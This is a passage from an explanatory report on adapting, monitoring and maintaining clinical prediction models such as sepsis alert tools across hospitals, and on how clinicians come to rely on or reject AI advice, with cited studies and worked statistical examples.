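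Youssef and colleagues say that even a small amount of local data from a short period can be valuable for fine-tuning, but they give no accuracy figures. The results for Epic's version 2 also leave it unclear how much local training helps. Measured per patient, the general version's AUROC at Tufts was 0.86, in the middle of the 0.82 to 0.92 range for locally trained versions elsewhere. Measured per prediction, the general version did much worse, but the methods differed. Running both versions on the same patients would answer the question, but none of these studies included that comparison.

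After changing a model in any way, a site should test the new version on patients whose records it didn't use to make the change. Mass General Brigham trained its version on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from the spring and summer of 2024.

### Methods that need no data from the new site

*Domain generalisation* methods aim to produce a model that needs no local adjustment. A typical method trains the model on data from several hospitals and penalises it for relying on patterns that hold in only some of them, in the hope that the remaining patterns will also hold at hospitals outside the training data.

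The results have been disappointing so far. Such methods did not help across hospitals in the studies that Jeanselme and colleagues review, and their own design gave only modest gains between weekdays and weekends. The gap between its weekday and weekend versions was 0.014 for survival at seven days, compared with 0.032 for a network that ignored the timing of tests. At 30 days, the gaps were 0.013 and 0.020. The standard deviations were between 0.010 and 0.017. The theory behind the design covers only small changes in how staff order tests.

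*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) tests a simpler method for models that predict outcomes after surgery. The researchers weighted the training patients to resemble the average patient in a meta-analysis of published studies. This improved calibration in most settings but made no real difference to ranking. The benefit was clearest when they tested the models on all the external patients combined (p = 0.037), which makes sense because they had tuned the models to an average population. A hospital with unusual patients has less reason to expect an improvement.

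The same paper also reports that models developed on patients similar to those at the new site were better calibrated there. The rank correlation between patient dissimilarity and calibration error was 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. A site can compare patient characteristics before it has any outcome data of its own.

Training on data from many hospitals also looks promising, given Pike's results for measurement timing, although they are not conclusive.

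### What a small site can do

Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 11,215 encounters and 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, a single such hospital would need nearly a year to collect 100 cases, and refitting or fine-tuning a complex model on so few would be a mistake.

A small hospital can benefit from a larger partner's data. The model that Mass General Brigham trained on records from its whole system had an AUROC of 0.89 at the two small hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.92), about the same as at the academic and community hospitals. Hospitals without a parent system could pool their records with neighbours if they agree on how to define the outcome. Otherwise, the best starting point is a model that others have tested at hospitals with similar patients.

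A hospital can do some checks without a data scientist. While the model runs in silent mode, the vendor can count how many alerts a day each threshold would produce, and the ward manager can say how many her staff could handle. This takes a couple of weeks and requires no outcome data. A clinician can then read the charts of 50 consecutive flagged patients. If ten had sepsis, the PPV is probably between 11% and 33%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to reject a model whose alerts the vendor says are right half the time.

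To find the cases the model missed, which won't be among the flagged charts, the clinician can list everyone the hospital treated for sepsis during the silent run and look up each patient's highest score before treatment began. A few dozen cases are too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, but they will show if the model is missing most cases or if a laboratory result never reaches it.

*Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy* similarly notes that a research dataset too small to develop a model may still be large enough to test or update one. A small hospital should usually update a model by setting a new threshold and perhaps a new intercept. If nobody has time for even the chart review, the hospital cannot know whether the alerts are worth answering, and it should leave them off until a partner or the vendor can do the review.

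## Monitoring a model after it is in use

A local test measures how a model performs on the patients a hospital treated while the test ran. Later patients may differ, and the hospital may change its equipment or treatments. *Drift* is dataset shift that develops over time at one site. It is often gradual, but COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

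In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model because nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient less than a month earlier. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems before and after the first case. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

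| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the change. Even if none of the 3,525 absent patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come to only 14% of the remaining patients, and the actual figure was 21%. More patients must also have had high scores, either because they were very ill or because the model was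 misclassifying COVID-19 as something else.

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the number of alerts alone cannot show whether it changed. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. It flags 30 of those 50 and 95 of the others, so it raises 125 alerts with a PPV of 24%. If 150 patients have sepsis and the model works as before, it raises 175 alerts with a PPV of 51%. If only 50 have sepsis but specificity has fallen to 85%, it raises about 173 alerts with a PPV of 17%. Nurses would receive about the same number of alerts in these last two cases, but the model would have deteriorated only in the second.

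Pausing the alerts could be reasonable even if they were accurate. Staff had more alerts to answer during an emergency, and many hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial infections, so the response to an alert might not have suited a patient with COVID-19.

### Four things to watch

A hospital can monitor the data feed, the distribution of inputs and scores, the model's accuracy against outcomes, and how users respond. The times given here are typical for a hospital model and would be longer at a site with few cases.

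| What to watch | How soon a fault shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed: failed runs, missing values, late results | Minutes to days | Wrong values that look plausible, and any change in patients or treatment |
| Distribution of inputs and scores | Days to weeks | A change in risk among patients with the same inputs |
| Accuracy against outcomes | Months, or over a year for slow outcomes | Faults in small groups, and effects that treatment hides |
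| Users' responses | Days to weeks | Errors that users accept, and patients the model never flagged |

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) includes an interview with a computer scientist who had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher saw that the data made no sense. A check on the distribution of the values might have caught the error, but a check for missing values would not have, because the values were there.

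Doctors in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, could not see a similar fault in BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. For *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every prediction BEACON made there. The predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory result aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The software ran normally and produced a new score every five minutes. Tracking the age of each input would show such a problem at once.

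Doctors in the same unit noticed a different fault themselves and complained of frequent alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in a patient's first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had about as many of these early alarms as patients who stayed stable. The team stopped sending them because they did little to help doctors tell the two groups apart.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists other user responses besides complaints, namely clusters of overrides, IT support tickets and the time staff take to process an output. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system that tracks how often radiologists agree with radiology software. Agreement can be measured long before a final diagnosis is available, but a rise could mean either that the software has improved or that radiologists have stopped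 checking its output carefully.

### Testing for a change in the inputs

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares all the values of one input in two periods, not just their averages. For example, a hospital might compare 1,000 lactate results from its local validation with 1,000 from last month, each from a different patient.

1. For every lactate value, the analyst calculates the share of results at or below it in each period.
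2. She finds the value where the two shares differ most. If 70% of the older results but only 60% of the newer ones are at or below 2.0, and no other value gives a larger difference, the test statistic is 0.10.
3. She compares this with the largest gap that chance would plausibly produce. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the limit is about 1.63 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.073. The gap of 0.10 is larger, so the test reports a shift.

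*Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) reports using this test on a model in use during the pandemic. Lactate and albumin values differed from the training data in 2021 but not in 2023. Retraining the model in 2021 would have fitted it to partly temporary conditions.

The test becomes too sensitive with large samples. With 100,000 results in each period, the limit falls to 0.007, and the test will flag differences that have no effect on anyone's care. Running it on many inputs also produces more false alarms. If a model has 66 inputs that vary independently and each is tested at the 1% level, nearly half of all rounds of testing will flag at least one input by chance.

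A real shift in the data may also have little effect on a model's predictions. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients with chronic conditions will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. In mid-2023 its monitoring system flagged a change in lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme, caused by a new test kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted that March. Noori and colleagues calculated that, without a correction, the predicted risk after 18 months would have been off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%.

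The monitoring system detected the effect of the new kit within a few months, whereas the outcomes of the first affected patients would not have been known for a year. But it took an investigation to find the cause and therefore the remedy. The remedy is to convert the readings, as in Butler and colleagues' example of mismatched monitors.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should use separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a loss of accuracy. The Clalit case supports this, since the predictions had hardly changed even though the data clearly had.

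### How long a loss of accuracy takes to show

Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and its model normally catches 60% of them. The standard error of one month's sensitivity is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50), or about 0.07. If sensitivity falls to 0.50, the drop is only 1.4 standard errors, which chance often produces. Over two months there are 100 cases and the standard error is 0.049, so the same drop is about 2 standard errors and harder to attribute to chance.

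Two months is optimistic because the measured sensitivity will vary around 0.50, so the hospital would have only about an even chance of seeing a drop of two standard errors by then. For an 80% chance, it would need about 190 cases, which would take nearly four months. Meanwhile, the model would miss five more cases a month than staff expect. A small hospital with nine cases a month would need about 21 months to collect 190.

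Checking every month creates a further problem. If the hospital raised an alarm whenever one month's sensitivity was two standard errors below normal, it would have about a 24% chance of a false alarm each year. A control chart deals with this by accumulating evidence over time. One common type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, works as follows:

1. The analyst sets a target and a standard deviation from a period when the model worked well, here 0.60 and 0.07.
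2. Each month, she subtracts the observed sensitivity from the target. She then subtracts an allowance, often half a standard deviation (0.035), so that small chance dips do not build up.
3. She adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero.
4. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, here four standard deviations (0.28).

In this invented example, the model deteriorates at the start of month 3.

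| Month | Sensitivity | Shortfall after the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.055 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.045 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.105 | 0.305 (alarm) |

With these settings, the chart takes about five months on average to detect a fall from 0.60 to 0.50, and it gives a false alarm about once in 28 years. Halving the limit would cut the average delay to about three months but raise the false alarm rate to about one every three years. The lower limit seems better for a sepsis model, since investigating a false alarm every few years is a small burden compared with missing cases for two extra months.

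Noori and colleagues used the same allowance and the four-standard-deviation limit to watch for a widening gap in BEACON's accuracy between groups of patients. But they had to estimate the normal level and its variation from only two time windows, so the real false-alarm rate could be very different from the textbook rate.

A monthly average can also hide short failures. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues examined 2.9 million records from Epic's missed-appointment model and found that it performed worse during severe weather. On such days, warning schedulers not to rely on the scores would be more useful than retraining the model.

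In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) designed a CUSUM chart that updates after every patient instead of every month. In its simplest form, the chart adds up the differences between each patient's outcome (1 or 0) and predicted risk. Because nobody knows when a change might have begun, it calculates this sum from every possible starting point and keeps the largest. To set the alarm limit, the software simulates many sequences of outcomes in which the predicted risks are correct, then picks a value that only a fixed share of them, such as 10%, ever cross.

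The chart was tested on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. During the pandemic, the chart raised an alarm for a version that was not retrained, while a version that kept retraining on new patients stayed well calibrated. In simulations, retraining increased the median delay before an alarm by 80 patients after a large change. The chart raised an alarm for retrained models less than half the time after a small change, often because the model had already adapted.

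### When treatment changes the outcome

The control chart and the retrained model both depend on outcomes that the original model may have changed. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would have had the event without extra treatment, so its PPV is 50%. Staff treat all 200 and prevent 40 of the events. The records now show 60 events among the 200 flagged patients, a PPV of 30%.

Sensitivity appears to fall too. If another 50 patients had the event without being flagged, the model identified 100 of the 150 patients who would have had it without intervention (67%), but the records show 60 of 110 (55%). A control chart would eventually raise an alarm, even though the model was preventing 40 events. If staff then began ignoring the alerts, the recorded PPV would rise back to 50%, and the model would seem to have recovered.

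*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on how predictions affect the outcomes they predict, contrasts two medical examples. A hospital that predicts a readmission may prevent it with better follow-up, which makes the prediction look wrong. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death, the patient's death makes the prediction look right.

For sepsis, alerts can instead raise the recorded PPV, because the care they prompt counts towards the definition of sepsis. Alerts can also change the model's inputs. In Bern, staff ordered more laboratory tests after BEACON's alerts, so the model had fresher data on the patients it had already flagged than on the others.

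#### Retraining on treated patients

Retraining on these records can turn an apparent fault into a real one. The new model would estimate a 30% risk for patients like the 200, which is their risk *with* the extra treatment. If the alert threshold were 40%, the new model would not flag the next 200 such patients. Staff would not give them the extra treatment, and 100 would have the event instead of 60. A model retrained on those records would estimate a 50% risk and flag such patients again, so patients' care would depend on which version was running.

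*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes the same problem with EuroSCORE2, a later version of the heart-surgery score. A new score fitted to today's patients would reflect their risk when doctors have already seen the old score and perhaps acted on it. A doctor who mistook this for the risk without special precautions would underestimate the danger.

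#### Harmful predictions that look accurate

Retraining can also make a harmful policy look better supported. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and gives the treatment only to patients with the best prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

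In a hypothetical example, there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growth group and 40 of the fast-growth group survived six months, and the model's AUROC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow-growth group and 20 of the fast-growth group survive. Twenty more patients have died, but the monitoring team would see the AUROC rise to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

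A calibration check would reveal the change in this case, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if a team retrained the model to correct this, it would give a well-calibrated prediction of 20%, which would seem to justify withholding treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whom the hospital treated before it used the model. Their proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no input and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. A fall in AUROC is a sign of benefit if a hospital that treated no one starts treating high-risk patients, while a rise is a sign of harm if a hospital that treated everyone starts treating only patients with a good prognosis. They also prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment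 has not changed outcomes and so was useless for the treatment decision.

Real treatment policies are rarely all-or-nothing, so hospitals can't rely on these rules alone. A hospital should also track the outcome it cares about, such as the number of deaths among all eligible patients. That number would have risen in the radiotherapy example, although other causes can also change it.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

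To measure accuracy properly, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to the flagged patients if nobody had acted on the score. The most direct way is to withhold a random share of the alerts. Because the choice is random, the patients whose alerts are withheld should resemble the other flagged patients. The method assumes that staff treat them as they would if the model did not exist, but doctors who have come to rely on alerts may look less closely at a patient who has none.

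The harm from withholding alerts can be estimated in advance. In the earlier example, treatment prevented 40 events among 200 flagged patients, so withholding the alert for 20 of them would lead to about four preventable events. A PPV of 50% measured on those 20 patients would also be imprecise, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to five points would require withholding the alert for 100 patients, which would lead to about 20 preventable events.

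Withholding alerts from some patients is hard to defend when hospitals know the alerts are effective. It is much easier to defend when nobody knows whether they help, as with many sepsis tools, because the patients who receive the alerts could be worse off. The Bern team is running BEACON within a randomised trial in which parts of the intensive care unit switch between periods with and without alerts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests testing at intervals, with a fixed number of cases each time, to see whether predictions are still affecting outcomes. Fewer patients would go without alerts than under permanent withholding, but a change between tests would go unnoticed.

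A second approach is to model the treatment. An analyst estimates each patient's chance of going untreated and gives more weight to untreated patients who were likely to receive treatment. An untreated patient who had a 20% chance of going untreated counts as five people. No patient loses an alert, but the method works only if the records contain every important reason for treating someone and some patients of every kind go untreated. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, a few unusual patients will determine the result. Feng and colleagues add that these chances are hard to estimate while doctors' trust in the model is still changing. *Ethical considerations* notes that most UK health services lack the digital systems to record treatments in enough detail.

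Feng and colleagues propose monitoring only untreated patients and comparing their outcomes with the risks the model predicted. Overall accuracy would be misleading because untreated patients mostly have low scores. The comparison at each level of risk is valid if, among patients with the same score and other recorded details, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened to them without treatment.

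The chart can also work if doctors' choices bias the results by a constant amount. Suppose that 30% of all patients with a given score would develop sepsis without treatment, but only 24% of those whom doctors leave untreated do, because doctors recognise some of the sicker ones. If the rate among untreated patients rises to 34% and doctors are choosing as before, the true risk has also risen by ten points. If doctors became better at recognising sick patients at the same time, the chart would show a smaller rise. In a simulation of that worst case, the chart's chance of detecting a real change fell by 30%.

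Heavy reliance on the model weakens this kind of monitoring. When Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone above a 50% predicted risk, the chart took much longer to detect a change that mainly affected high-risk patients, because hardly any of them remained in the data. The ethical problem with these statistical methods is that patients may keep receiving care based on a bad model if the assumptions are wrong.

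The third option is to use outcomes recorded before anyone could act on the scores, such as those from silent mode. This withholds nothing from current patients, but it assumes that patients and care have not changed since, which is what monitoring is meant to check. A hospital could instead use an outcome that occurs before treatment takes effect, such as whether a clinician who examines the patient at the time of the alert finds signs of infection. This takes staff time and works only if the early finding predicts later harm well. The clinician should also examine some unflagged patients without knowing anyone's score, because the alert may otherwise influence what she finds.

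### How many hospitals monitor, and who pays

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 79% of US hospitals with predictive models said they monitored or evaluated at least some of them after implementation, and 58% said they did so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know". *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey with a slightly broader group of hospitals and found that 53% monitored most or all of their models.

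Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and it did not measure how good their monitoring was. Owens and colleagues' interviews with 21 experts suggest that monitoring is often minimal. One informatics chief at a major academic centre said the team had begun by checking models once a year, because five years earlier nobody was checking anything. The researchers found no structured and well-funded maintenance plan, even at large academic institutions, though their sample was small. Their findings are compatible with the survey's, because a yearly check would count as monitoring in the survey.

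*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's structured monitoring programme. The programme's plans cover whether each system is running properly, is still accurate and still benefits patients and clinicians. Each plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must respond to a change and what that person should do. The last two are easy to neglect. In the national survey, 74% of hospitals said that several groups were accountable for evaluating their models, which may leave nobody clearly responsible for switching one off.

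Vendors often leave monitoring to their customers. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, radiologists generally wanted vendors and hospitals to share responsibility, though several thought hospitals should bear most of it because they owe patients a duty of care. Two suggested that vendors should compensate hospitals for their feedback, perhaps with a discount.

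For now, hospitals mostly pay for monitoring out of their own budgets. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports that the IT workforce at UCLA Health has grown from under 300 before 2013 to more than 1,000, and that reimbursement has not kept pace. Those figures cover all IT work, so they are weak evidence of what monitoring models costs. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a review of the work that continues after installation, found too little comparable evidence to estimate a typical cost.

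Money seems to affect which hospitals check their models. AHCJ's *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those in larger systems. Liability also gives hospitals a reason not to check. Owens and colleagues point out that institutions are not always liable for harms they did not know about, so a hospital that monitors a model may become liable for harms it discovers.

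Small hospitals could reduce the cost of monitoring by pooling the work with other hospitals. The FAMOS system processes data within each hospital and shows results across sites without sharing patient information. Its developers have tested it only in simulated conditions at two sites in Britain's National Health Service. Meanwhile, a small hospital can track missing inputs, the age of laboratory results and the number of alerts per day without waiting for outcomes.

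## How users come to follow or ignore a model's scores

A hospital can check a model's data feed, inputs and accuracy every day and still not know what its staff do with the scores. Researchers have often tried to find out by asking users. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare. Only 57 measured trust, and 41 of those asked users to rate their own trust.

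### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour, how far a person's decisions follow the tool. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) describes *appropriate reliance* as telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly.

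Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians at Emory Healthcare. About 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44% said so for the critically ill. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show whether the same clinicians would dismiss a real alert about a critically ill patient.

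People's stated trust in a model can differ a good deal from how they act on its recommendations. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 21 short fictional cases to each of 68 health professionals, 59 of whom were nurses. Each case came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, which were deliberately wrong in 11 of the 21 cases. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

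On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones. They still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%), and they rejected 16% of the correct ones. These averages don't prove that anyone accepted advice they doubted, because some participants may have distrusted and rejected a wrong recommendation while others trusted and accepted it. But a hospital that saw only the lower trust ratings might have expected its staff to catch far more than half of the errors.

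### What an agreement rate hides

The simplest measure of reliance is how often users agree with the tool. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, report counts that show what this measure leaves out. In their study, 22 endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether each video showed cancerous or precancerous tissue. They did this with and without an AI tool that highlights suspicious areas, and made 1,034 decisions with the tool.

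| | Diagnosis matched the advice | Diagnosis differed from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 715 (correct advice followed) | 165 (correct advice rejected) |
| Advice wrong | 99 (wrong advice followed) | 55 (wrong advice rejected) |

The endoscopists agreed with the tool in 814 decisions (79%), and 715 of those diagnoses were correct and 99 were wrong. In the other 21%, the endoscopists disagreed with the tool and were wrong 165 times and right 55 times. Overall, they were right 74% of the time and the tool was right 85% of the time, so they would have done better on these videos by always agreeing with it.

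Users who agree with a tool equally often can make very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, and two doctors each agree with it 80% of the time. The first follows all 80 correct recommendations and rejects all 20 wrong ones, so she makes no mistakes. The second rejects 20 of the correct recommendations and follows all 20 wrong ones, so he makes 40 mistakes.

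Even the four-way table can't show whether the advice influenced anyone. In 79 of the 99 decisions that matched wrong advice, the endoscopist had given the same wrong diagnosis without the tool. In the other 20, the endoscopist had changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Some experiments, including *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, count every match with wrong advice as automation bias. This rule will overstate the effect of the advice whenever the cases are hard enough for people to make the same mistakes unaided.

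### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, and they distinguished two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as starting antibiotics because of a sepsis alert when the chart shows no sign of infection. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Omissions are harder for a hospital to detect because the log contains no alert or dismissal.

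The habit of following wrong advice may not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups.

The term *algorithm aversion* comes from forecasting experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. People who had watched a model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. However, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which non-experts preferred algorithmic advice and experts did not.

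Rejecting advice is aversion in this sense only if the advice is better than the person's own judgement. Endoscopists kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice in 154 decisions, which Roser and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion. Some of them may instead have looked at the highlighted area and disagreed. In interviews, the endoscopists often could give no reason except that the advice did not feel right.

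### Experiments that plant wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. The best-known example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

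| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was correct | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. When a suggestion was too high, the inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow it.

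These figures are of limited use for predicting results in a clinic because the researchers planted wrong suggestions for 30% of the 40 mammograms. Sánchez notes that this is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy would average about 62%. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time and they were equally easy to mislead, it would average about 77%. But each error might be more likely to mislead them when errors are rare, because people who rarely see a tool fail have less reason to check it.

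The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment also doesn't show how they would have graded the same 12 without one. A wrong grade may be only one step from the correct one, so it doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. For scans that the AI wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

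Specialists can make errors of omission too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which ten mammography readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. On the cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those images when the readers had the tool.

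False flags did no such harm in that study. On normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool. One normal mammogram had three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading unaided, but only two did with the tool. The low scores may have reassured them. The researchers chose many cases that the tool got wrong, so the size of these effects in ordinary screening is unknown.

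Wrong advice from language models can also mislead doctors. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half could consult a language model's unaltered suggestions on six cases. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of those cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Their training did not prevent this, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

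Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why, but the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model the wrong questions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, physicians received suggestions by voice while questioning the patient. The researchers saw signs of overreliance.

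### Why the results disagree

The radiologists and nurses in these experiments often followed wrong advice, but the dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues studied mostly ignored advice, whether good or bad. The 223 dermatologists classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, first on their own and then with AI advice. The relevant decisions are those in which the advice contradicted the first answer and one of the two was correct. The same comparison is possible for the endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study, who gave diagnoses with and without the tool.

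| | Dermatologists | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer wrong, advice correct: changed to the correct answer | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 86 of 240 (36%) |
| Own answer correct, advice wrong: changed to the wrong answer | 82 of 569 (14%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

The dermatologists corrected 139 mistakes and introduced 82, a net gain of 57 in 5,352 decisions. This matches the improvement of about one percentage point reported by Küper and colleagues. Because the dermatologists relied little on the advice, they avoided most of the errors it could have caused, but they also missed over 1,200 chances to correct a mistake. The endoscopists were more willing to change their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong, and they gained more because it was usually right.

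Part of the difference probably comes from who the users were. The dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience and judged the kind of image they see at work. Most of Choudhury and colleagues' participants were nurses, who had to evaluate a diagnosis they might not normally make.

Whether people answer before seeing the advice may matter as much. The dermatologists did, and people tend to stick with a judgement they have already made. Choudhury and colleagues' participants saw the case and the recommendation together, and could only accept or reject the recommendation, not give a diagnosis of their own. Rejecting a plausible diagnosis is harder for someone who has no alternative in mind.

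The experiments' figures also measure different things. Choudhury and colleagues' 50% includes people who would have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided, whereas the dermatologists' 14% includes only those who abandoned a correct answer. A hospital can't use either figure to predict how often its own staff will follow a model's errors.

### Conditions that favour following or rejecting advice

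#### Experience

Experienced users generally rely less on AI, which helps them only when their own judgement is better than the advice. In Roser and colleagues' study, the four experts followed good advice less often than the non-experts but were not noticeably better at resisting bad advice. Correct advice led the experts to change a wrong diagnosis in 16 of 57 cases (28%) and the non-experts in 70 of 183 (38%). Wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct diagnosis in 5 of 18 cases (28%) and the non-experts in 15 of 52 (29%). These numbers are small.

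Leroy and colleagues found a larger difference when 21 clinicians assessed children's records for autism. When the tool was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. But the reported percentages imply only four such decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so the result is weak evidence.

#### Seeing the tool make mistakes

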